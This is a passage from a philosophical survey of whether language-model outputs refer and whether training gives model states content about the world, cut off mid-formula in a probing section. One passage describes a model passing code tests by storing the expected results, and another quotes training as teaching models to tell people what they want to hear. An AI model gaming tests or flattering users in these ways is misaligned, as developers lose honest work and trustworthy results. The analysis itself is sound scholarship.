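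Stone and Stojnić go further and argue that words don't need intentions behind them at all. Someone who means to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat" and so use the word "bat" without intending to. A doctor might also mistakenly send a nurse a message meant for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm". If the nurse then tests a patient at 4 pm, the nurse isn't wrong to think the message meant something.

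These cases show that what words mean on an occasion can differ from what their producer intended. But the doctor and the tennis player were both trying to speak English, so the cases don't show that words can have meaning when their producer intends nothing. Someone who accepts only the thin condition can agree with Stone and Stojnić about all of them.

### The argument that outputs are meaningless

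Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend a short argument:

1. An expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if its producer has certain intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models don't have these attitudes.
3. So the outputs of language models have no meaning.

They support the first premise with examples. In one, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they assume she means that kind of bat. Most people would still judge that Sita has said something false. If so, her intention determined which kind of bat her word referred to, even though her audience had good reason to interpret it differently.

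A speaker's intention can also determine which variety of English they are speaking. The sentence "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in Britain, but is about footwear in Canada. But speakers can't mean whatever they like. Sita can't use this sentence in Toronto to tell Canadians about a car, because she has no reason to expect them to understand it that way.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a speaker always needs attitudes that connect her words to one set of conventions, because any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages. They say this in reply to the objection that intentions only select among meanings that words already have. The attitudes can be implicit. Sita has separate concepts for the two kinds of bat, the animal and the equipment. If her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat", that concept's role in producing the word is her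 implicit intention to talk about the animal.

This undemanding account of intention makes the second premise harder to defend, since something inside a model might play the same role. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for doubting it:

- Tokenisers divide text according to how often strings of characters occur, so tokens often aren't units of meaning.
- The token "bat" gets the same vector whether it stands for an animal or for equipment.
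- The same kind of network can learn from protein sequences, and its vectors don't indicate whether its data are words or amino acids.
- Training teaches a model which tokens follow which, so any implicit beliefs it has are about tokens.

They contrast a model with a person, Sita, who gives directions from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. Sita remembers facts about the subway and puts them into words. The model computes a probability for each possible next token and picks one, partly at random.

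The claim about "bat" is true only of the vector a model starts with. The model then adjusts each vector to its context, and on Stone and Stojnić's account this is how it can separate the two words spelled "racket". Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that separating two senses doesn't make either vector about anything, because vectors have endless possible interpretations. But so do patterns of activity in Sita's brain, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye assume that her concept is about the animal. Their second premise therefore needs support from a theory of what gives internal states their content, and such a theory might apply to models too.

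### Deference and apparent meaning

Luke's case seems to show that a word can get its reference from a community with little help from its user. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that someone can refer to Peano while knowing nothing true about him. But they deny that getting a word from a community is enough to refer with it, and cite Kripke's own condition in support. In their version of the case, Lucy reads the false claim about Peano on a web page. She defers to the page's author because she acquired her concept of Peano from the page and uses the name to express that concept. If she later named a pet aardvark "Peano", she would have a second concept, and she would be talking about the mathematician or the aardvark depending on which concept led her to use the name. They argue that a model has no such concepts and so can't defer.

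They also criticise Cappelen and Dever's idea that a name used by an AI system refers to the dominant source of the information the system received in training. If a famous boxer is the dominant source for the name "Muhammad", then when the system tells a customer also named Muhammad his credit score, it would be referring to the boxer. This is a good objection to assigning one source to each spelling, but it is weaker against a theory on which each use of a name has its own source, since the score and the name may both have come from the customer's own file.

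If a model's outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why they seem meaningful and why people can learn from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by, in effect, pretending that a competent English speaker produced the text. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it answers that a bat can. On their view, nothing makes "bat" in this answer mean the animal. But the answer would be irrelevant and obviously false if "bat" meant the sports equipment, so a reader who wants to learn something should assume that it means the animal. The reader can gain a true belief this way, although the chatbot hasn't asserted anything.

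This account explains useful answers better than it explains errors. A reader who always chose the most informative interpretation would tend to favour interpretations that make the text true, but Guinzburg took ChatGPT's claims about her essays in their ordinary sense and found them false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that this is part of the pretence, but then the output, like the ants' trail, is not actually false.

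### Libraries and photocopiers

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explore how a model's text could have meaning even if the model has no beliefs, desires or intentions. Their view, "bibliotechnism", develops Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. On this view, an author's words have basic meaning and copies have derivative meaning. If a page blows into a malfunctioning photocopier, the copies still mean what the page meant, even though nobody intended to make them.

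But language models often produce entirely new text, which has no original. Lederman and Mahowald raise this problem and answer it by comparing simple programs. One copies words at random from human text. Each word it prints inherits a meaning, but if the words happen to form "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole is an accident, like a sentence the wind blows into sand. Another program takes a human sentence and replaces each name in it with a name from elsewhere, so "Shakespeare was born in 1564" might become "Plato was born in 1564". Even if nobody has written this before, it is meaningful, and false. The name comes from one source and the structure from another, which suggests how a machine could inherit predication as well as reference.

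A language model doesn't usually take its structure from a single sentence. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that its sentences can be meaningful if the model is causally sensitive to whether its training text is intelligible, meaning that someone could understand it by following the conventions of English. A sentence can be grammatical but unintelligible, like "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." As a rough test, they ask what would happen if the training text were different. Models trained on intelligible text mostly produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

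Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model could be trained on a language they call English*, which has the same syntax as English but entirely different meanings. If the text had the same statistics, the model would learn the same parameters and produce the same outputs. They conclude that models are sensitive to statistics and not to intelligibility. But speakers of English* would understand the training text, so the example changes the text's meaning without making it unintelligible. A bibliotechnist can say that the output's meaning changes too, just as "water" means something different on Twin Earth. A model could also be sensitive to intelligibility by responding to statistics, in the way that a photocopier preserves words by responding to ink.

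Lederman and Mahowald's more serious worry is about copying. A copy means what the original means only if the process preserves that meaning, and someone who copies a book carelessly may lose it. When a model combines words into a claim that nobody has made, there is no original claim whose meaning it could preserve. Their account therefore requires that the meanings of words and the ways of combining them be preserved even without an original claim.

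### A new name for a real person

The library comparison works less well when a model invents a name. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet criticising the French monarchy, played a critical role in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre.

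Most of the words in this description could inherit their meanings, because people have long used "pamphlet" and "monarchy" in the same way. "Marion" and "Starlight" have histories too, but those histories don't lead to Robespierre. If someone in the training data had already called him "Marion Starlight", the model would have failed at the task of making up a name. So the name has no earlier use from which to inherit its reference. Sensitivity to intelligibility could explain why a name appears at that point in the sentence, but not why it refers to Robespierre.

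The description might fix the name's reference, as Le Verrier's description did for "Neptune". But Le Verrier could intend to name whichever planet fitted his description, so an intention may still be needed. The description also may not be specific enough, since much of it fits Louis Antoine de Saint-Just, another member of the Committee of Public Safety who died in the Thermidorian Reaction. A human player could rule out Saint-Just because she had Robespierre in mind. A model that produces one token at a time may not have settled on anyone when it wrote the name. If it had first written "Robespierre" in notes hidden from the user, the new name could take its reference from "Robespierre".

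In a second example, Lederman and Mahowald imagine asking a model to make a new picture out of typed characters, name parts of it, and describe it using those names. They think this is well within models' abilities. No one in the training data could have referred to these parts, because the picture didn't exist until the model made it. Grindrod's account has a similar limit. If models are only consumers in Evans's sense, they rely on producers who deal with the thing named, and here there are none besides the model.

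Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for accepting the library account of ordinary output while denying that such new names refer. Denying this would matter little if the only examples were guessing games. But a coding agent may create a file, name it, and later report that it has deleted the file, and the user needs that report to be true or false.

### If models have attitudes of their own

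Stone and Stojnić describe the wider dispute as a choice about which of three claims to reject, since they can't all be true: chatbots' outputs are meaningful, meaningful outputs require communicative intentions, and chatbots don't have such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the first claim. Someone who accepts it can argue that models do have intentions. If GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, Kripke's account of how people introduce names would apply to the model without changes.

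Lederman and Mahowald think the best support for this is interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. A good explanation makes accurate predictions across many circumstances and is easy to use. "The apple fell because it wanted to" is a poor explanation because we have no independent way to tell when an apple wants to fall. "She bought coffee because she wanted some" is much better because it lets us predict, for example, that she won't want more after drinking a lot.

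Suppose someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history and asks for a description of Lu. The model might answer that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. It would be very hard to predict this answer from the model's parameters, but easy if we suppose the model believes Lu is a professor. Attributing this belief can help even when the model invents something. If it claims, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. Interpretationists don't need to claim that models are conscious or intelligent, and Lederman and Mahowald point out that on many views even sardines have beliefs.

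Many philosophers, however, reject interpretationism, and useful predictions about beliefs may not establish the intentions that reference requires. Stone and Stojnić point out that post-training rewards particular texts rather than the expression of any particular claim, so a reward might favour answers containing certain words whatever those words mean. They also doubt that choosing the highest-scoring text involves the commitment that distinguishes an intention from a mere goal. An interpretationist can reply that what matters is how well intentions explain the behaviour, not how it came about. Stone and Stojnić report that Cappelen and Dever now hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, but complain that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what its communicative intentions would be.

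Lederman and Mahowald treat novel reference as some evidence that models have attitudes. That evidence is only as strong as the judgement that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre. Asking the model further questions could help an interpretationist decide whether it does. The case for saying that the model had Robespierre in mind would be stronger if its answers consistently fitted Robespierre and excluded Saint-Just than if they shifted between the two men.

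### Intentions from makers and users

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* (Wheeler, 2025) argues that the designers' intentions are enough for reference. Wheeler and his son are both called Samuel and share an email account, to which their bank sends automated messages addressed to "SAMUEL". The bank's general purposes and the forms its customers filled in determine which Samuel each message is about, although nobody at the bank has either man in mind. Similarly, a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" can display a truth without intending anything, because its makers designed it to do so. Wheeler thinks ChatGPT's sentences can be true or false because its designers succeeded in making a system that gives true answers to questions.

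He denies that ChatGPT joins human communication chains. In his view, its training uses people's posts only as data about word sequences, as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring about their content. Some of his evidence is ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which by its own description comes from public documentation, not introspection.

Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams could build the same model for different purposes, one to measure the probability of sentences and the other to serve as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful text. Stone and Stojnić add that the engineers of older systems, such as programs that turn weather data into forecasts, decided which words would express which information. Nobody at OpenAI decided what ChatGPT would refer to by "those pieces" in its conversation with Guinzburg.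 The designers may have a general intention that ChatGPT should use words as English speakers do, but that wouldn't make "Marion Starlight" a name for Robespierre rather than Saint-Just.

Wheeler also suggests that ChatGPT treats names more or less as descriptions, as Searle thought people do. That fits the case of "Marion Starlight", but it brings back the problem of Gödel and Schmidt. If a model's only information about Peano came from the false sentence that Luke read, its word "Peano" would refer to Gödel. The model's sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" would then be true, and a user who corrected it would be wrong.

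The reference might instead come from the user, who may intend the invented name to refer to whoever the text describes best. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that generates random prompts and happens to produce theirs. They judge that "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre, though no user intended anything. A defender of users' intentions could disagree, since intuitions about such a strange case aren't very firm. But the defender would also have to say that when one model writes instructions for another and no person is involved, the new names in their messages refer to nothing.

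Cappelen and Dever earlier proposed that words have whichever meaning would give an interpreter the most knowledge. This can rule out meaning in sentences written by the wind, because they are too random to learn from. Lederman and Mahowald reply with the example of a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, with a croak that sounds like "rain". English speakers could use the croak to predict the weather, but it isn't the English word "rain".

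### Reference without intentions

The remaining option is to deny that words need intentions to be meaningful. Pepp, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, uses the philosopher David Kaplan's distinction between subjectivist and consumerist semantics. In subjectivist semantics, words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of the person who produces them, while in consumerist semantics they get it from the language, whatever their user thinks or intends. Pepp argues that human language involves both, whereas the meaning of a model's text is entirely consumerist, which makes the text different from human speech but doesn't make its meaning an illusion. Hattiangadi and Schoubye count Pepp's *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) among the works that compare a model's output to a copy.

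This view needs a different explanation of why the owner's "Napoleon" refers to his aardvark and not to the emperor. Perhaps a word keeps its established reference unless someone does something to change it. The owner had to intend to give "Napoleon" a new use, but he might not have needed any intention to continue the old one. A model could then keep using "Napoleon" for the emperor without intending to continue that use.

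The drawback is that a parrot could do so too, since it has no plans to give the name to anything else. Stone and Stojnić's account offers a way to exclude the parrot, because it requires the system to organise what it receives into words and to select among those words when it produces an utterance. A language model might do this, but a bird that merely repeats sounds doesn't.

New names are harder to explain, because English has no existing meaning for "Marion Starlight". Lederman and Mahowald point out that if models have no attitudes but the names they invent can refer, we need a new theory of how names are introduced. Stone and Stojnić hold that people coin words through conventional moves in conversation, which their language faculty carries out automatically. A request for a made-up name, followed by text that uses one, might count as such a move. "Marion Starlight" would then be a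 genuine name, but something in the conversation or in the model would still have to make it refer to Robespierre rather than Saint-Just.

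## Whether training gives a model's states functions about the world

If something inside GPT-4 made "Marion Starlight" refer to Robespierre, it was presumably an internal state already about Robespierre. On a teleosemantic theory, a state can be about him only if selection or learning has given it a suitable function. Language models learn, but it is disputed whether their training gives any of their states a world-involving function, one whose success depends on how things are outside language and not only on which words follow which.

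### A task that concerns only text

Many texts repeat the false claim that we taste sweetness only at the tip of the tongue and bitterness only at the back, and pre-training rewards a model for predicting what those texts say.

As Grindrod reports, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued on teleosemantic grounds in 2021 that this kind of training concerns only language. Butlin infers what a system's parts need to represent from what the whole system is for. A medical chatbot whose function is to diagnose patients needs to represent whether the user has a rash. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had the function of continuing a text in a likely way, and for that it needed information about words and their order. He concludes that it could represent the word "rash" but not rashes.

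GPT-3 also got about 64% of the questions right in a trivia test, which might suggest that it represented facts. Butlin's answer is that true sentences are often common ones. GPT-3 could say that Richard I was king of England before John because many sentences say so, and a system that works this way should repeat popular mistakes as well. Nor does it help that people used GPT-3 for practical tasks. People open paint tins with screwdrivers, but that isn't why screwdrivers have the shape they do, and Butlin thinks only the uses that shaped a system can give its states content. (He has since modified his position, according to Grindrod.)

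### Contact with the world through text

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can give a model's states functions about the world. On their view, a state needs both a causal-informational relation to the world and the right history of selection. They first posted their paper in 2023 and expanded the argument considerably in a 2025 revision.

They find the relation in the text itself, because people who live in the world wrote it. Even word order reflects how things are. Caesar's "I came, I saw, I conquered" lists events in the order they happened, and people say "here and there", starting with what is nearer. Patterns like these run through any large body of text, so a model that learns them also picks up information about what people were describing.

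A language model's connection with the world is indirect, but so is most people's connection with enriched uranium, which they have only read or heard about. Coelho Mollo and Millière count a language model as one more link in the chain of testimony. Its states would then be non-basic representations, whose content depends on people's thoughts and words but doesn't require anyone to interpret the model.

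This doesn't establish that a model's states have content, because carrying information isn't enough for content, as they acknowledge. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a resemblance between a model's states and the world isn't enough either, unless the model exploits it in a way that explains its success at a task. Whether the states are about the world therefore depends on what the tasks are. The paper treats models' confinement to text as the main obstacle to content about the world, but concludes that such content is a real possibility.

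### Rewards for accurate answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function from its ultimate functions. The proximate function is to predict the next token, and success at it depends only on text. An ultimate function is something the model achieves by predicting tokens, as a heart moves blood by contracting. A model has a world-involving function if one of its ultimate functions is to describe the world accurately.

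Their main argument is about post-training, and in particular about preference tuning. Engineers show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and adjust the model to favour answers like the preferred one. In the simplest version of the argument, the judges consider nothing but factual accuracy, and the engineers use a method called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). If A is the answer the judge preferred and B is the other one, the method adjusts the model's parameters to reduce

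loss = −log σ(β[log(*p*(A)/*p*₀(A)) − log(*p*(B)/*p*₀(B))]).

Here *p* is the probability the model now gives to an answer, and *p*₀ is the probability it gave before tuning. The constant β controls how closely the model keeps to its earlier behaviour, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start, *p* equals *p*₀ for both answers, so the bracket is 0, σ gives 0.5, and the loss is about 0.69. If tuning doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the bracket becomes log 4. With β = 1, σ then gives 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22.

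According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, this process keeps and strengthens internal states because they carry information that helps the model give accurate answers, so those states acquire the function of tracking the relevant facts. A tuned model can still fail at this function, as a diseased heart can fail to pump, and its false answers then count as misrepresentations rather than meaningless noise. Accuracy is the clearest case, but judges may also reward helpfulness, which can depend on the world too. For example, whether instructions for descaling a kettle are helpful depends on whether they remove the scale.

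However, the formula has no term for truth. It takes from the judge only which answer is A and which is B. If the judge is wrong about the facts, the formula makes the false answer more probable. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) makes the related point that truths about the world reach language models in general only through the people who supply their training text and ratings, and that those people can easily distort those truths.

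The argument is also limited in scope. Coelho Mollo and Millière say it applies at least in domains where preference tuning emphasised accuracy. If the judges compared a thousand answers about medicine and none about medieval Japan, it is unclear why tuning would have given the model's states about Emperor Kanmu a function.

### Predicting text by tracking its causes

Coelho Mollo and Millière's second, more tentative argument is that pre-training can sometimes give a model's states functions about the world without any judges. It relies on the fact that possible descriptions far outnumber the situations they describe.

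Suppose a body of text reports 100 football matches, and a report of any match can be phrased in 1,000 ways. A model could memorise 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 reports. Or it could store the 100 results and the 1,000 phrasings separately, as 1,100 items, and combine them as needed. A model with a limited number of parameters will do better with the second method, which requires states that correspond to who won.

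The same point can be put in terms of information theory. An efficient code uses −log₂ *p* bits for a token to which the model gave probability *p*, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/8 takes three. Predicting text better is therefore equivalent to compressing it into fewer bits. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when an orderly part of the world has produced the text, the most efficient compression follows the structure of that part of the world. They think this is most plausible where strict rules limit what can come next, as in Othello-GPT, a model trained on records of a board game. Ordinary text is much messier, and they expect the argument to work there only in limited domains.

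They add that a model may acquire a temporary function from its prompt. If a user pairs several colour words with the numbers that specify those colours on a screen, then asks for the numbers for "cyan", the examples set a standard of success that depends on colours. Some researchers think that models handle such prompts through something like a brief learning process within the conversation. It is harder to see this as selection in the sense teleosemantics requires, because the parameters don't change, so the model doesn't retain what worked after the conversation ends.

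The pre-training argument counters Butlin's claim that a text predictor needs to represent only text. But it doesn't show that the hidden causes a model tracks are the facts. What someone writes about the tongue depends most directly on what she believes about it. When writers are well informed, a model can predict them equally well by tracking the facts or their beliefs, but tracking beliefs works better when a mistake is popular.

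### Lowering the loss as selection

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) give a simpler argument that doesn't depend on whether anyone rewards accuracy. They argue that reducing the loss is already a form of selection, because training tends to preserve arrangements of parameters that reduce prediction error, just as natural selection tends to preserve traits that raise fitness. They conclude that an arrangement's function is whatever role it played in reducing the loss.

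There is an obvious difference between the two processes. Mutations are random, whereas training changes each parameter *w* in a calculated direction:

new *w* = old *w* − η × (the rate at which the loss rises with *w*),

where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this matters, because either process gives a clear sense of a goal and of success or failure in pursuing it. Teleosemanticists who already accept learning from feedback have little reason to disagree. A child who claps again because her parent smiled isn't varying her behaviour at random either.

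If this is right, training gives a model's states functions, but this doesn't yet show that the functions concern the world. Goldstein and Levinstein's answer resembles Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from pre-training. A system that represents some physics can more easily predict the words of a physics textbook, so selection for good predictions can also be selection for tracking the things the book describes. In the version they published in 2026, Goldstein and Levinstein caution that systems can meet some of the usual conditions on representation to varying degrees. A robot vacuum cleaner may meet a few of them slightly, though they think language models meet them to a much higher degree.

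One could state the general idea without mentioning biology by saying that a symbol means whatever it has been optimised to reflect accurately. This explains why a map is about a city and not the reverse, even though each carries information about the other. The mapmaker adjusted only the map to make the two fit, and training likewise adjusts only the model to make it fit its data. But the data are texts and ratings, so a literal reading of this proposal would make a model's states about those. To show that the states are about tongues or uranium, a defender also has to say that fitting one thing can be a way of fitting another.

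### Whether tuning is too marginal

Grindrod objected to an early version of Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument because he doesn't think pre-training alone gives a model's states world-involving functions. If engineers trained a model on an elaborate artificial language whose expressions had no connection with the world, the model would probably still predict the language well and produce convincing new text in it. Success at prediction therefore doesn't require content about the world.

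This case shows only that a model could learn to predict a language that is about nothing. It doesn't show that a model trained on English has learned nothing about the things that led people to write what they wrote, because a meaningless language has no such things for a model to learn about.

Grindrod also finds it odd that having content could depend on fine-tuning, because fine-tuning isn't what made language models impressive. GPT-3 outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on a range of tasks without being fine-tuned itself. The abilities that led people to ask whether models' words mean anything come mostly from pre-training.

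In their revision, Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system has content doesn't depend on how impressive it is. Simple animals have states with content, and a complex machine might produce impressive results without any. A short period of tuning could therefore add little to a model's abilities and still introduce a standard of accuracy that wasn't there before. They are right, and the premise of the objection has also become less plausible. As they observe in 2026, fine-tuning has become more and more central to what models can do.

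### Whose standard the training applies

Even if tuning is important enough to give a model's states functions, those functions may not be about the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that language models face serious and neglected difficulties in meeting the teleosemantic requirement of a selection history. It concludes that a pre-trained model's states represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together), and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in texts and ratings. The paper leaves open whether models can understand anything, because it holds that understanding doesn't require states directed at the world.

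The claim about fine-tuning is a smaller concession to sceptics than it first appears. Whether a rater believes something is a fact about her, not about text, so a state with the function of tracking her beliefs would depend for its success on something outside language. And a state that represents her as believing that we taste bitterness only at the back of the tongue has a content that involves tongues. To exclude the world from the state's content altogether, a sceptic would have to say that the state represents only which strings of words raters will approve.

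Cojocariu (2023) discusses this question in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, which appeared in 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023. In his view, teleosemantics gets its plausibility from animals such as frogs. A frog whose visual system responds to the wrong things goes hungry, so its states are tested against the same world they represent. A language model is instead tested by raters, who may care about facts but judge a piece of text, and their judgment reaches the model as a number that makes similar text more or less likely. Cojocariu concludes that the model's selection history is connected to the world only through the raters.

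The example of Joan's teacher raised a similar problem for Dretske, whose theory seemed to depend on the content of the teacher's own thoughts. That dependence is fatal to a theory of the most basic representations, but Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that a model's states are basic. A child may learn the difference between alligators and crocodiles entirely from a parent who corrects her guesses about pictures in a book. It would be strange to deny that her thoughts are about crocodiles because she borrowed the parent's standard, so borrowing a standard doesn't by itself seem to prevent a state from being about the world.

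Cojocariu's second argument is about causes rather than selection. A fly controls the activity of a frog's detector from moment to moment, so the firing stops when the fly goes away. Fires are among the remote causes of a model's parameters, but no fire controls its current states. He imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars, where gravity is about 0.38 of Earth's and going outside means entering a lethal near-vacuum. The settlers' use of words such as "heavy" and "outside" gradually changes to suit their surroundings, but the model keeps suggesting that people step outside for some fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' own writing.

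The story illustrates well how a model can be out of date, but a person who has just woken from a long sleep on the spaceship might give the same advice. We would say that she had a false belief about what was outside, not that her thoughts had no content. Many human thoughts also lack the moment-to-moment connection, including everything anyone now thinks about Aristotle. Cojocariu can reply that people have other states in direct contact with their surroundings, and a text-only model has none. His deeper view is that living things achieve contact with the world in experience, before language, and that teleosemantics only describes it afterwards. Someone who accepts that will reject Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument regardless of the training history, but also gives up teleosemantics as an account of where content comes from.

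### A thousand rated answers

An invented example helps compare these positions. A company tunes a model on 1,000 pairs of answers to questions about everyday science, with one true answer and one false answer in each pair. A rater marks the answer she thinks is true. The raters get 950 pairs right. The other 50 are about taste. The raters all remember a diagram of the tongue from school, so they choose the false answer that we taste bitterness only at the back of the tongue. After tuning, a question about bitterness activates an internal state, S, which leads the model to give that answer. What does S represent?

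The hypothesis that training rewarded true answers fits 950 of the 1,000 pairs. The hypothesis that it rewarded whatever the raters believed fits all of them. The better fit alone doesn't settle the question, because in teleosemantics, content doesn't depend on how many cases fit. A vervet's call can mean *eagle* even if most of the calls are false alarms.

On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, the tuning was for factual accuracy, so S represents bitterness as tasted only at the back of the tongue, and S is wrong. A user who knew the facts would agree. But training rewarded S 50 times, and its answer was false every time. If S's function depends only on its own history, it is hard to see how S acquired the function of tracking the facts about taste. Perhaps a more general mechanism for answering accurately earned its function on the other 950 pairs and passed it on to S as a derived function,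 like that of the chameleon's new shade of brown. Whether this is possible depends on how the model works inside, because it would need to have such a mechanism and not a separate adjustment for each topic.

If *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* is right that tuning redirects states towards human beliefs, S represents people as believing that we taste bitterness only at the back of the tongue. The raters do believe this, so S is accurate. The strongest evidence for this reading is what would happen if beliefs and facts varied separately. If the raters changed their minds and tongues stayed the same, the rewards would change. If tongues changed and the raters didn't notice, the rewards would stay the same. In symbols,

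P(reward | belief, fact) = P(reward | belief).

The frog's reward depends on the fly itself, whereas the model's depends on the fact only through the rater. A pellet may produce exactly the same signal in the frog's brain as a fly, but the frog gets no meal from it.

Facts are still relevant to the other 950 pairs. The raters believe most of those answers because the answers are true and somebody once checked. A fact leads to a belief, the belief to a choice, and the choice to a change in the parameters, and one has to decide which link in this chain S is about. The same difficulty arose in Neander's antelope example.

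Goldstein and Levinstein's claim that lowering the loss is selection doesn't settle whether S has the function of tracking the facts or the raters' opinions. Tracking the facts lowers the loss on 950 of the 1,000 pairs, and tracking opinions lowers it on all of them. In their 2024 version, they even described training as teaching models "to tell people what they want to hear". On Cojocariu's account, S isn't about tongues in its own right, and only the raters are mistaken. Grindrod would say the falsehood is in the model's sentence, whose words have their ordinary English meanings whatever S represents.

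The company could change the result by changing the ratings. If it deleted the 50 pairs, the remaining 950 would fit both hypotheses perfectly. If a specialist in taste reversed the 50 choices, the true answer would win in all 1,000 pairs, and the raters' original opinions would match only 950. S itself would then have a record of producing true answers. With the original data, the belief reading seems better for S, because nothing in S's own history supports a reading in terms of the facts. For states that deal with the other 950 topics, there may be no determinate answer.

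### Tests, proofs and actions

Developers can reward a model without using raters. Suppose a model writes a program to sort lists of numbers, and the training software runs the program on 200 lists and gives a reward only if every result is correct. If the program fails on one list, there is no reward, even if every programmer in the company thinks it works. So the model's states can lead to reward only through what the program does when a computer runs it, not through anyone's opinion of it.

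This removes the rater from the moment of reward, but passing the tests now stands in for success. A program that stored the right results for the 200 lists would also pass every test, though it would be useless for any other list. The model's states that produced it might have the function of passing the tests rather than sorting numbers. People also wrote the tests, and an error in a test plays the same role as the raters' false belief about the tongue.

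A proof checker, which is software that verifies each step of a formal proof, is an even purer case. Its verdict doesn't depend on what mathematicians believe, but it concerns only whether strings of symbols follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A reward based on that verdict is therefore not a reward for getting anything right outside a language. Cojocariu's objection that selection relies on the raters' judgement is much weaker here, but Butlin's objection that the task is about symbols still applies.

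Rewards for physical actions could meet both complaints, but giving a model a body isn't enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model divides an instruction into simple steps and a separate controller moves a robot. The language model isn't trained further on the robot's successes and failures, so its states gain no new functions. Training on images doesn't guarantee new functions about the world either. CLIP, which is trained on images and captions, succeeds or fails only at matching them. By contrast, developers train models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA to turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. In 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière gave Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series as more recent examples, in which training keeps some states because they help the robot choose successful actions.

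How much this changes depends on how the system is trained. If a robot earns a reward only when the cup ends up on the shelf, a rater's mistaken belief about the cup makes no difference. But if it learns by copying recorded movements, the immediate standard is agreement with the recording, just as in pre-training it is agreement with the text. The cup then matters because people chose to record movements that had worked.

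Coelho Mollo and Millière also point out that many current systems combine a language model with a search tool, a memory and the ability to run code. It is unclear whether content would then belong to the model, to one component or to the whole system. They suggest that content produced by such unusual histories may not match human concepts. For example, a state shaped by program tests might represent something like *code that passes*, which programmers have had little need to treat as a separate concept.

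### Identical models with different histories

If history determines content, two models with identical parameters could differ in what they represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this and illustrate it with two cases.

In the first case, engineers train a model, M₁, with pre-training and preference tuning. They also give a second model, M₂, random starting weights, which by chance exactly match those of the finished M₁. M₂ has never processed any text. It is the language-model counterpart of Swampman, and Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise deny that its states have content, although a user could not tell the two models apart. As with Shea's swamp monkeys, even brief learning would begin to give M₂'s states functions.

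In the second case, which Coelho Mollo and Millière call "Lucky Pre-Training", M₂ does learn from text but receives no preference tuning. By another coincidence, it ends up with the same parameters as M₁, which received both pre-training and preference tuning. Their two arguments give different results here. If pre-training can produce world-involving functions in some domains, M₂'s states have content in those domains, and would have had it without the coincidence. But the states that got their content from preference tuning in M₁ have no such content in M₂.

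Suppose both models then say that we taste bitterness only at the back of the tongue, and that in M₁ the state behind this answer got its content from tuning. On their account, M₁ has an internal state that misrepresents the tongue, while the matching state in M₂ doesn't represent it at all. Both models' sentences may still be false, if their words inherit their meaning from human use. This difference between the internal states is hard to accept if we attribute content to predict what a system will do, since the models will always do the same thing. It is easier to accept if we attribute content to explain how a system came to be good at something, because M₁ became accurate through correction and M₂ by luck. Telling which model is which would require the training records, since their parameters and answers are the same.

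## Evidence from inside trained models

Experiments can test much of a teleosemantic account of a model, although they can't distinguish M₁ from M₂. On such an account, an internal state represents something only if the state carries information about it, the model uses the state because it carries that information, and training kept the state for that reason. Researchers can check the first two conditions in a finished model. For the third, they also need to know how training produced the model.

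### Probing and intervention

When a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a separate, usually small program that researchers train to predict some fact from these numbers. Suppose they want to know if the activations carry information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. They record the activations for thousands of sentences, train the probe on most of them, and test it on the rest.

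Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains how a probe's success measures information. Let *Z* be the property and *h* the activations. The information that *h* carries about *Z* is

I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*),

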